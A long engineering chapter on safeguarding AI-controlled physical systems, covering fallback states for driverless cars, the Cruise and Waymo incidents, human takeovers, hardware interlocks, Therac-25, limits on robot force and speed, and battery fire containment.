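Bloomfield and Rushby propose layering the safeguards, as nuclear plants do. In their example, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The conventional emergency system would eventually detect an obstruction and brake hard. A safety system between the two, with its own AI perception, detects an unidentified object early and changes lanes, which makes harsh stops rarer.

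The middle layer does not extend what the conventional layer can detect. If conventional software can't recognise a car coming from the side at an intersection, only AI perception protects against it.

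## Choose what the system falls back to

People can still be in danger after a monitor switches away from the AI in time, if the fallback controller then brings the system to the wrong state. For a metal press, the right state is clearly a full stop, because a stopped press can't crush anyone and can safely stay stopped until a mechanic repairs it. An aircraft in flight has no state in which it can safely remain until it is repaired.

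### Can the system stop?

The fallback a system needs depends on how long it can go without control before someone gets hurt, and how much of its normal function is needed to prevent that harm. If help can arrive within that time, shutdown is enough. Otherwise something has to take over sooner, and the designer must determine whether reduced performance is enough to prevent harm or the system needs a second channel with full capability.

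| System | Rough time it can go without control | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Metal press | Unlimited | Shutdown |
| Train | Usually hours | Shutdown, though a burning train should first leave a tunnel |
| Ventilator | A few minutes at most | Reduced performance, such as a fixed breathing rhythm until a nurse arrives |
| Reactor cooling | Minutes to hours | Reduced cooling for days after shutdown |
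| Airliner | Seconds to minutes | A second full channel, because it still has to land |

Switching off the main process may not be enough to make a system safe. In a nuclear reactor, control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at about 6 percent of full power at first and about half a percent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts and then 15. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators that powered the cooling, and three cores melted.

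Extra copies of a backup don't help much against an event like that. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) cite the nuclear industry's lesson that backups must differ in design before the chance of losing all of them becomes extremely small. A second copy of a neural network is an especially poor backup because it produces the same wrong output from the same input.

One system may also need several fallbacks. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a driverless car has to keep driving with reduced ability after some faults, but only has to reach a stop after others.

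### The minimal risk condition

A car falls between the press and the aircraft because it can stop almost anywhere, but may cause a crash if it stops in a motorway lane. Engineers use *minimal risk condition* for the stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach, and *minimal risk manoeuvre* for the drive to it.

The manoeuvre begins when the driving system detects that it can no longer drive properly, reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or gets stuck. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons, including a failed power supply, flash ice and passengers who interfere. The system then picks a place to stop, in its lane or on the shoulder, and brakes. A remote operator must then decide whether the vehicle should rejoin traffic, drive slowly to a better place or stay where it is.

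More equipment has to keep working if the system is to reach a better place to stop. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared stops in its lane after 10 seconds. If the nearest shoulder is a kilometre ahead, the car needs 45 seconds to reach it at normal speed and stop. Its power, steering and some ability to perceive the road have to last that long.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is too strong. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes this condition from a safe state, because its risk may be higher than society accepts. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".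 But in an April comment, *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), the engineering body SAE noted that the draft text did not require companies to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place.

A stranded vehicle may have no good option. If it has stopped in a motorway lane, staying there is dangerous, but moving to the shoulder could fail partway. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the operational design domain so that a car doesn't drive where its only possible stop carries an unacceptable risk. This would rule out some roads that the car can handle when nothing fails.

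### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

After the light turned green, a woman entered the far crosswalk against her signal. The robotaxi accelerated while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path, about 21 feet ahead.

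Immediate braking would have avoided the woman. The software sent the braking command half a second later, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

About a twentieth of a second later, the robotaxi began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a wheel on her leg. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

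Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over or kept it still, depending on the kind of collision. The software mistook this one for a side impact. The choice of fallback therefore depended on the same perception that had just failed. The software had stopped tracking the woman before the impact and never recognised that she was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

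Two cruder functions worked better. The car had braked because it detected something in the space ahead, without identifying it. The dragging ended because the woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, which triggered a mode that slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then the car was already moving. If the software had kept the car still until they responded, they could probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman speculates that Cruise chose to move cars quickly because earlier robotaxis had angered the public by blocking streets.

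Investigators reported no hardware or software breakdown, so a search for broken parts would not have revealed this hazard. Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems and changed it so the car would have stayed still in the same situation. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company's fleet drives over four million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with Cruise's flaw could have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

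### When a whole fleet stops

Waiting for a person to check would have been the right response in the Cruise crash, but it works badly when hundreds of cars wait at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that, from about 5 pm, these confirmation requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

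Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which the regulator defines as stops that need outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops were caused by ordinary traffic jams, not dark signals.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing, reports over 1,500 robotaxi stalls, though it words this as the number of cars, and says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

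Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. A problem that affects many cars at once can quickly overwhelm a team of that size. In an invented example, each car needs help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so 25 assistants are busy on average. If a blackout makes 800 of the cars request help every three minutes, the company needs about 150. Staffing based on ordinary days assumes that cars need help independently of one another, which is not true in a blackout. A blackout can also cut the connection between cars and assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage it covers also knocked out cellular networks.

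Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should shorten the queue, but more cars will then cross dark intersections without a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do this, although assistants had confirmed an unknown share of them. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

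A fleet can also stop because of a fault in the service itself. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

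Engineers can find such problems by putting the fallback through the same hazard analysis as the AI. They might list hazards such as "the car pulls over while a person is under it" and "800 cars stop within the same hour". An analyst who considers one car at a time will never list the second. Once it is listed, the designer can add a step to the fallback. For example, a car that has waited a minute at a dark signal could turn into a side street and park, provided it has not been in a collision.

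### People as the fallback

Many systems hand control to a person when the AI reaches its limits. In a *conditionally automated* car, the driver may do something else but has to take over on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

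An average is a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer. In one experiment in the review, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, one driver in a hundred needs more than 7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 210 metres in 7 seconds. Making the request much earlier solves only part of the problem, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

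Some cars give drivers far less time to take over than even the average driver needs. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lanes. The cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied ordinary journeys in cars whose drivers must supervise the automation throughout. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and picked out 2,031 in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after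 the automation switched off.

Drivers may have taken over because a conflict was already getting worse, so this does not show that the automation would have done better. But it does mean that a handover rarely ends the danger at once, even when the driver is supposed to be watching. The moment of the switch is therefore too early to count a takeover as a successful fallback.

Supervisors' loss of skill and attention matters most when the AI is reliable, because its few remaining failures are likely to be difficult. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots, who had not been trained to fly it by hand at high altitude, stalled it.

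The driver should therefore not be the last fallback. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of drivers woken from sleep, the car stopped 30 seconds after the takeover request.

A remote assistant can be awake and trained, but depends on a radio link and may have other cars waiting. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) into seven American companies found that communication delays varied between them, which suggests each sets its own limit. None disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how close a service is to overload. Kröger and Brettin add that an operator sees a stranded car's surroundings mainly through the car's own sensors. If those sensors caused the stop, the operator may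 be unable to judge whether the car can move.

### Checks for a fallback

The system must be able to reach the fallback state from every state in which the AI may operate, which extends the switching rule to the whole journey. It therefore needs enough energy to get there. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A car should head for a charger while it still has enough charge to sit through a long traffic jam on the way.

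The fallback also needs regular testing, because a backup that seldom runs can break without anyone noticing. The test should match the heaviest demand it could face. A robotaxi company could send its assistance centre hundreds of simulated requests at once while cutting some of the connections. Staff need practice as well. Cruise had a written crisis plan, but Koopman reports that employees did not follow it after the crash because it was "too manually intensive".

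The fallback should work without the AI's own sensors. A self-driving car can brake to a halt in its lane without them, but to pull over it has to know what is beside it and underneath it. The fallback that needs the least information often leaves the system in a worse position. Designers can include both a simple fallback and a more demanding one, and permit the second only when independent sensors confirm that the way is clear.

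Finally, the system needs a rule for when the AI may resume. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved. For an opaque component, that confirmation may be impossible, because an operator can verify that the rain has stopped or that a camera works again, but not that a network will never repeat an output nobody can explain. After an unexplained stop, the rule must therefore use conditions that the operator can check. It might let the car continue slowly, on a route that avoids similar places, and require a truck to take it to the depot if it stops again.

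## Fit hardware safeguards that do not depend on the AI

Hardware safeguards act directly on a physical quantity such as current, pressure or force, regardless of what made it too large. A fuse in the battery container melts when too much current flows through it, whether the cause is a bad command from a neural network, a crashed program or a damaged cable. Runtime monitors and fallback controllers, by contrast, are usually software, so they need a working computer and correct data.

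### What the main devices limit

| Device | What it limits | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Current | A thin metal strip heats up and melts, which breaks the circuit |
| Contactor | Connection to the power supply | An electromagnet holds a heavy switch closed, and a spring opens it when the magnet loses power |
| Relief valve | Pressure | A spring keeps the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it |
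| Mechanical stop | Range of movement | A solid block stands in the way |
| Torque limiter | Force | A clutch slips when the motor pushes too hard |
| Interlock | Access to a dangerous part | Opening the guard door cuts power to the motor |
| Light curtain | Access to a dangerous area | Light beams cross the opening, and the machine stops when something interrupts one |
| Watchdog timer | Silence or delay | A timer counts down and stops the machine unless the controller resets it in time |

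The textbook chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain why hardware safeguards can be better than a more reliable component. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the higher pressure makes the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure low, so thinner walls are enough. Making a neural network more accurate is like thickening the walls, because its remaining mistakes can do just as much harm.

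These devices also have weaknesses. A 200-ampere fuse may carry 250 amperes for hours, so it protects cables from a large overcurrent but doesn't protect cells from a small one. A contactor can weld shut when it opens under heavy current, so designers often put two in series. A watchdog timer stops a machine if its controller crashes, but not if the network keeps sending the wrong command on time.

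A light curtain has to be far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a hand can reach it. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the curtain must be at least 60 centimetres away. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.5 seconds, the hand can travel a metre, and the curtain no longer protects the worker even though it still detects the hand. Maintenance staff therefore need to measure the stopping time as well as test the beams.

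### Separate shutdown systems

Chemical plants and refineries usually have two control systems. The ordinary one keeps temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets. The other, called a *safety instrumented system*, acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, by shutting off the feed or the heat. The process industry's standard for these systems is IEC 61511.

Suppose the ordinary level sensor in a tank sticks at "half full", so the controller keeps filling the tank. The safety system has its own sensor, which detects the high level, and its own valve, which closes. Engineers usually choose a valve with a spring that closes it when the power or air supply fails, so a power cut causes a shutdown instead of preventing one.

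Nuclear plants add a limitation system between the control system and the shutdown system. In a hypothetical reactor, the control system keeps the output near 100 percent. At 104 percent the limitation system reduces the output, and at 110 percent the shutdown system drops the control rods into the core. In many real reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall by themselves when the current stops.

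An opaque AI component can sit in the control or limitation layer, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for cars, but it should have no part in the shutdown system.

Even in the control layer, a bad AI component can increase the risk by triggering the shutdown system too often. If the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, it will fail about once every 10,000 years at one demand a year, but about once every 100 years at two demands a week.

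### AI control of a distillation tower

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber manufacturer, has let AI control part of a chemical plant in this way. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI and sponsored the fullest account of it, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI controls a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic controllers had not managed this.

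Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The AI began operating the valves directly only after those six months. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The AI had to stay within rule-based limits, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could switch the AI off.

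In early 2022 the AI ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product below specification. The test then continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI maintained the liquid level with 40 percent less steam than manual control. The AI has been in routine use for more than four years.

These figures come from the companies that sell and use the system, but they are good evidence that AI can be useful even with conventional interlocks around it. They are weaker evidence that the interlocks make it safe, because Control Global does not report how often the limits or interlocks had to act. The tower was also a favourable choice, because the process changes slowly enough for people to supervise it and the plant already had its safeguards before the AI was installed.

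### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating tumours with radiation. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had fitted earlier models with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were in use.

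The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced from a much stronger electron beam. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the software registered the correction, so the machine combined X-ray settings with the equipment position for electrons. A concentrated beam hit the patient, who died three weeks later. AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads under the same conditions, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

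The beam overwhelmed the dose sensors, so they indicated a low dose. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error. At a training centre in Chicago, students made so many odd corrections that they blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week. The error injured nobody there, because independent circuits kept the beam off. Few cases offer such a clear comparison between two machines with the same fault, one with hardware protection and one without.

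But the fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and its physicist found the reason only after hearing about the accidents in Texas. A hardware safeguard can hide a fault while preventing harm. If somebody had investigated the blown fuses earlier, AECL might have found the error before it harmed patients. Operators should therefore record and investigate every trip, meaning every time a safeguard stops the machine.

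AECL first responded by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key, which operators used to correct entries, and to tape its switch open. This addressed only one cause, and in January 1987 a different software error led to another overdose in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. It required a hardware interlock on the turntable that moves the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment.

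AECL also added a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. Previously, the beam shut off only after three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds. Leveson and Turner note that the new circuit protects against a wide range of hardware and software errors. Another change was an independent sensor for the turntable's position, which AECL announced 17 months after a consultant had recommended it.

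### Force and speed limits for robots

Factories have traditionally kept robots behind fences, but many now let people work next to them. The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It became a harmonised standard in the European Union in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Regulators there now presume that a robot complying with the standard meets the safety requirements the standard covers.

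*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions. The new edition creates a class for weak robots, whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Their safety functions need only safety integrity level 1. All other robots need level 2, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. They must also have a reduced-speed function that limits them to 250 millimetres per second or less.

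Where people and robots share a space, designers can prevent contact or make it harmless. They can prevent it by making the robot slow down as a person approaches and stop if necessary, which requires a sensor that detects people reliably. Otherwise, they can limit the robot's force and speed so that a collision doesn't injure anyone.

The force limits come largely from research on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The highest safe speed is

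*v* = (*F*/√*k*) × √(1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H),

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the tissue, and *m*_R and *m*_H are the masses of the robot and the body part that take part in the collision.

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a forearm. The standard's method counts the forearm as 2 kilograms, because part of the upper arm moves with it. With an illustrative force limit of 160 newtons and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the robot may move at up to 0.62 metres per second. If the contact lasts less than half a second, the method allows twice the force, so the speed limit doubles to 1.24 metres per second.

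A forearm trapped against a table cannot move away, so the term 1/*m*_H becomes zero, the lower force limit applies, and the safe speed falls to 0.25 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard's formula does not treat a trapped body part separately, and recommend that designers do so.

The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The standard's method uses half the mass of the moving parts, plus the load, but the real value depends on the arm's posture. The estimate is often too high, which makes the robot needlessly slow. In some postures it is too low, so the robot may move too fast. A neural network that chooses its own movements might use such a posture even if the engineers never tested it.

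A sharp tool concentrates force on a small area, so its force limit must be lower. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the standard's second part, therefore does not use the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool and the object the robot handles, can qualify as safe for collaboration.

Hartmann and colleagues see a possible shift in the standard from physical stops to software-monitored limits. Such software can be much simpler than the AI and meet a high integrity level, but it isn't inherently independent, as a steel block is, so engineers have to test its independence.

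### Tests of independence

A safeguard is independent of an AI component if nothing that makes the AI fail can also disable the safeguard. Engineers can check this in five ways:

- Give the AI a false sensor reading and see whether the safeguard still trips. It will do so only if it has its own sensor. The Therac-25's new shutdown circuit used the machine's existing dose sensors, the same kind that the overdoses had overwhelmed. Clinics in Yakima and Halifax chose to fit an additional one.
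- Cut the power to the AI's computer, then to the safeguard. The machine should end up in a safe state both times.
- Crash or overload the AI's computer. The safeguard should keep working because it runs on another processor or needs none. The hypervisor in the rover experiment separated programs on one computer, but a hardware fault in that computer could still have stopped them all.
- Check who maintains both systems, and how. If a technician calibrates both sensors against the same faulty instrument, both will be wrong.
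- Try to change the safeguard's trip setting from the AI's computer and from every network connected to it. This must be impossible.

A relief valve passes the last test easily, because someone has to turn a screw to change its pressure setting. Electronic safeguards need deliberate protection, such as a physical key switch that blocks changes during operation. The Therac-25 lacked such protection, since its own software let operators change interlock limits. ISO 10218 now calls for checksums on safety settings, which reveal a change but do not prevent it. It also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats to the robot.

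*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. A wiring diagram that shows a separate contactor is therefore not enough evidence that the contactor is independent of the AI. If the AI's computer supplies the signal that opens the contactor, a crash could leave it closed. Even a safeguard that passes all five tests can fail with the AI in a fire or flood, which affects estimates of the remaining risk.

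### Harm within the limits

A fuse doesn't prevent the battery network from sending 150 amperes into frozen cells, because 150 amperes is a normal current. Engineers can add a thermostat that opens the contactor in the cold, but only if they know that cold charging is dangerous. Physical limits protect against a known kind of excess even when its cause is unknown, but they don't protect against a harmful action that exceeds no limit.

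Hardware limits on dose, force or speed do not prevent every harm. Too little radiation can be as harmful as too much, because an underdose may leave a tumour alive. In 1986, Therac-25 users also discussed faults that gave patients 10 to 30 percent less radiation than intended, which a circuit that detects overdoses would miss. Similarly, a robot can stay within every force and speed limit while handing a worker a hot metal bolt.

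Designers can set tighter limits to stop more harmful actions, but the machine will then trip more often when nothing is wrong. Each needless trip of a nuclear plant is costly, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that expert operators may have to help complete the shutdown. Factory workers who keep losing production to a sensitive light curtain have a reason to bypass it, just as pilots may switch off a collision-avoidance system that interferes too much.

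Faulty sensors cause some of these trips, and voting can prevent most of them. Suppose a plant has three sensors and each raises a false alarm once in ten years. If any one sensor can stop the plant, it will have three needless shutdowns every ten years. If two must agree, it will have one in about 6,000 years, assuming the sensors fail independently and repairs take a day. The plant can still shut down when one sensor fails to respond.

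Voting does not help if the AI actually keeps pushing the pressure up to its limit, because the trips are then correct. Raising the limit to avoid them would use up the safety margin. It is better to restrict the AI's commands earlier, so that the pressure rarely comes near the limit.

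## Contain fire and other damage

Containment keeps fire, gas and debris away from people after every earlier safeguard has failed. Lithium-ion grid batteries are a good example because engineers have burned them in instrumented tests and several have caught fire by accident. The designer assumes that the neural network sent a bad command, the monitor missed it, the contactor stayed closed and a battery cell is now in thermal runaway.

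### What AI does in a battery plant

In 2025 and 2026, grid batteries used AI mainly for bidding and analytics. Bidding software, such as Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, forecasts electricity prices and decides when a battery should charge and discharge. Analytics software searches voltage and temperature records for cells that behave differently from their neighbours, so that staff can replace them before they fail. *Modelling approaches to detecting and preventing thermal runaway risk in Li-ion BESS* (Critchley, 2026) examines analytics alongside physical models and safety standards. A conventional battery management system runs beneath the AI, measuring the cells and opening the contactors when a measurement reaches a fixed limit.

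A bad bid therefore usually costs only money, unless the management system fails too. A missed warning is harder to notice, because nothing happens until the cell fails. Analytics may also have little chance of predicting many fires. *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a fact sheet from the American clean power trade association ACP, cites a review of battery failures by the Electric Power Research Institute. Most of the failures with root-cause data had begun outside the cells and modules, for example when stormwater or leaking coolant caused electrical arcs across several cells. Containment designers should therefore assume that the analytics will give no warning.

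### From a hot cell to an explosion

Thermal runaway begins when something heats a cell, such as overcharging, a short circuit or a fire in a neighbouring cell. The exact temperatures depend on the cell's chemistry, but at roughly 100 °C a protective film on the negative electrode starts to break down and gives off more heat. Above about 130 °C, the plastic separator melts, so the electrodes touch and a short circuit spreads through the cell. Near 200 °C or higher, the positive electrode also breaks down, releasing oxygen in many designs, and by then cutting off the current no longer helps.

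The cell then vents gases including hydrogen, carbon monoxide and electrolyte vapour. If the gas ignites at once, the flames heat the neighbouring cells; otherwise, the gas collects in the container and may explode later. Fire engineers call this kind of explosion a *deflagration*, in which the flame travels through the gas more slowly than sound.

| Stage | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
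| A cell heats up | Sensors, and a contactor that disconnects the rack | Comes too late once the cell heats itself |
| The cell vents gas | Gas detector that starts fans | The fans need power and must keep up with the gas |
| Runaway spreads to other cells | Gaps, heat barriers, water | Gaps and barriers take up space, and water may not reach the cells |
| The gas burns | Sprinklers or a gaseous agent | The agent can leave unburned gas behind |
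| The gas explodes | Panels that blow open and release the pressure | They limit the explosion but do not prevent it |
| The whole container burns | Distance or fire walls between containers | The owner loses the container |

Disconnecting a rack also leaves its cells charged. They can still burn hours or months later, and nobody can safely handle them in the meantime.

To illustrate how much ventilation a battery container needs, suppose it has 60 cubic metres of free space and the battery gas can burn once it makes up 10 percent of the air, its *lower flammable limit*. One module releases 1.5 cubic metres of gas over five minutes. Without fans, the average concentration would reach 2.5 percent, a quarter of the limit. If the module kept venting at that rate of 0.3 cubic metres per minute, the fans would have to supply about 0.3/0.025 = 12 cubic metres of fresh air per minute to hold the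 concentration there. Three modules venting together would need 36 cubic metres per minute, so the designer has to decide how many modules could fail at once. Pockets of gas near the failed module would also be much more concentrated than the average.

### Why a gaseous agent does not stop runaway

A flame needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Inert gases such as nitrogen put out a flame by diluting the oxygen, while agents such as Novec 1230 work mainly by cooling it. Both suit a room full of electronics because they leave no water behind.

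But the heat in a battery cell undergoing thermal runaway comes from reactions among the cell's own materials, which need no outside air. The fire-suppression agent puts out the flames around the cell but removes little heat from inside it, so the cell keeps venting gas and can still set off its neighbours. With the flames out, the gas accumulates instead of burning.

The testing company UL demonstrated this in the summer of 2020. *UL 9540A Installation Level Tests with Outdoor Lithium-ion Energy Storage System Mockups* (Barowy, Klieger and colleagues, 2021) describes three tests in a shipping container with explosion vents. The container held a 28.9-kilowatt-hour battery unit, divided into nine modules, and two partly filled units nearby. The researchers forced one cell into thermal runaway in each test and changed only the suppression system between tests.

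| | No suppression | Novec 1230 | Water spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first runaway to deflagration | 30 seconds | 44 minutes | 42 minutes |
| What had vented by then | One cell | One module | Four modules |
| Runaway in the first unit | All modules | All modules | Spread during and after spraying |
| Runaway in the unit to its left | All modules | All modules | One module, after spraying stopped |

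Novec 1230, the suppression agent, entered the container one minute after the first runaway and 43 minutes before the deflagration. In the test without suppression, the first gas to ignite came from a single cell. Each kind of test was run only once, so the exact times may be partly due to chance, but the agent clearly did not stop the runaway.

Water limited the spread better. It cooled the walls and the neighbouring units, and the unit in front stayed within its temperature limit, which it had exceeded in the other two tests. But water didn't stop the runaway in the first unit or clear the gas, and the deflagration happened while the spray was running. A battery container therefore needs ventilation even if it has good sprinklers.

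In all three tests, the gas concentration eventually exceeded the *upper flammable limit*, above which a mixture contains too little air to burn. In the test without suppression, the gas made up 40 to 60 percent of the atmosphere inside the container. A container in that condition may look safe from outside, but the mixture becomes explosive when somebody opens the door and lets in air.

### The McMicken explosion

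A year before these tests, a battery fire in Surprise, Arizona, led to an explosion. The utility Arizona Public Service kept its 2.16 megawatt-hour McMicken battery there in a walk-in container. Shortly before 5 pm on 19 April 2019, a cell failed and thermal runaway began to spread through its rack. Smoke detectors triggered the release of the fire suppressant Novec 1230. Firefighters later found white vapour drifting from the container and took gas readings before approaching. They opened the door at about 8 pm, and the gas exploded within minutes.

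*Four Firefighters Injured In Lithium-Ion Battery Energy Storage System Explosion* (2020), by UL's fire research institute (FSRI), covers the four firefighters who were seriously injured. Foskett's *UL FSRI releases report on battery facility explosion* gives a total of eight injured.

The suppression system had worked as its designers intended. According to NFPA Journal (2021), its dampers closed when it released the suppression agent, so that ventilation wouldn't weaken the agent. The closed dampers also trapped the flammable gas. The agent kept the gas from burning, and the container had no explosion vents. These design choices made sense for an ordinary fire, but not for a buildup of flammable gas.

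Investigators never agreed on what started the runaway. DNV GL, a consultancy working for the utility, blamed lithium deposits inside a cell. LG Chem, which made the cells, argued that the heat had come from outside, probably from an electrical arc. DNV GL also criticised the lack of ventilation and of heat barriers between cells, and an emergency plan that did not explain how to enter the container safely. As with the 787, engineers could fix these faults without knowing the cause.

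### The Moss Landing fire

The battery that burned at Moss Landing, California, was more than 500 times larger, with a capacity of 1,200 megawatt-hours according to EPRI's *Failure Event*. It was one of three that the power company Vistra owned at the site. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2025 Moss Landing Battery Fire* puts the number of modules at about 100,000. All the modules were in one building, the turbine hall of an old power station.

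On 16 January 2025 a battery module at the Moss Landing storage facility caught fire (EPA 2025). The first report came at 3 pm, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Fire at Moss Landing Energy Storage Facility*. Police ordered an evacuation and closed a highway, and firefighters let the fire burn itself out. Nobody appears to have been hurt. According to EPRI's entry, 80 percent of the batteries burned. That may be too high, because Batteries International's *Post-blaze flare ups warning at Moss Landing BESS* (2025) reports that crews then set out to disconnect around a third of the modules.

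Vistra still did not know what caused the Moss Landing fire in April 2026, according to Batteries International's *‘Too costly’ to repair part of California BESS after Moss Landing fire* (2026). Lookout, a local news site, quotes a complaint that investigators had also not explained why ordinary firefighting methods could not put the fire out. For containment, that question matters more than the cause. The fire could reach tens of thousands of modules because no barrier in the building stopped it.

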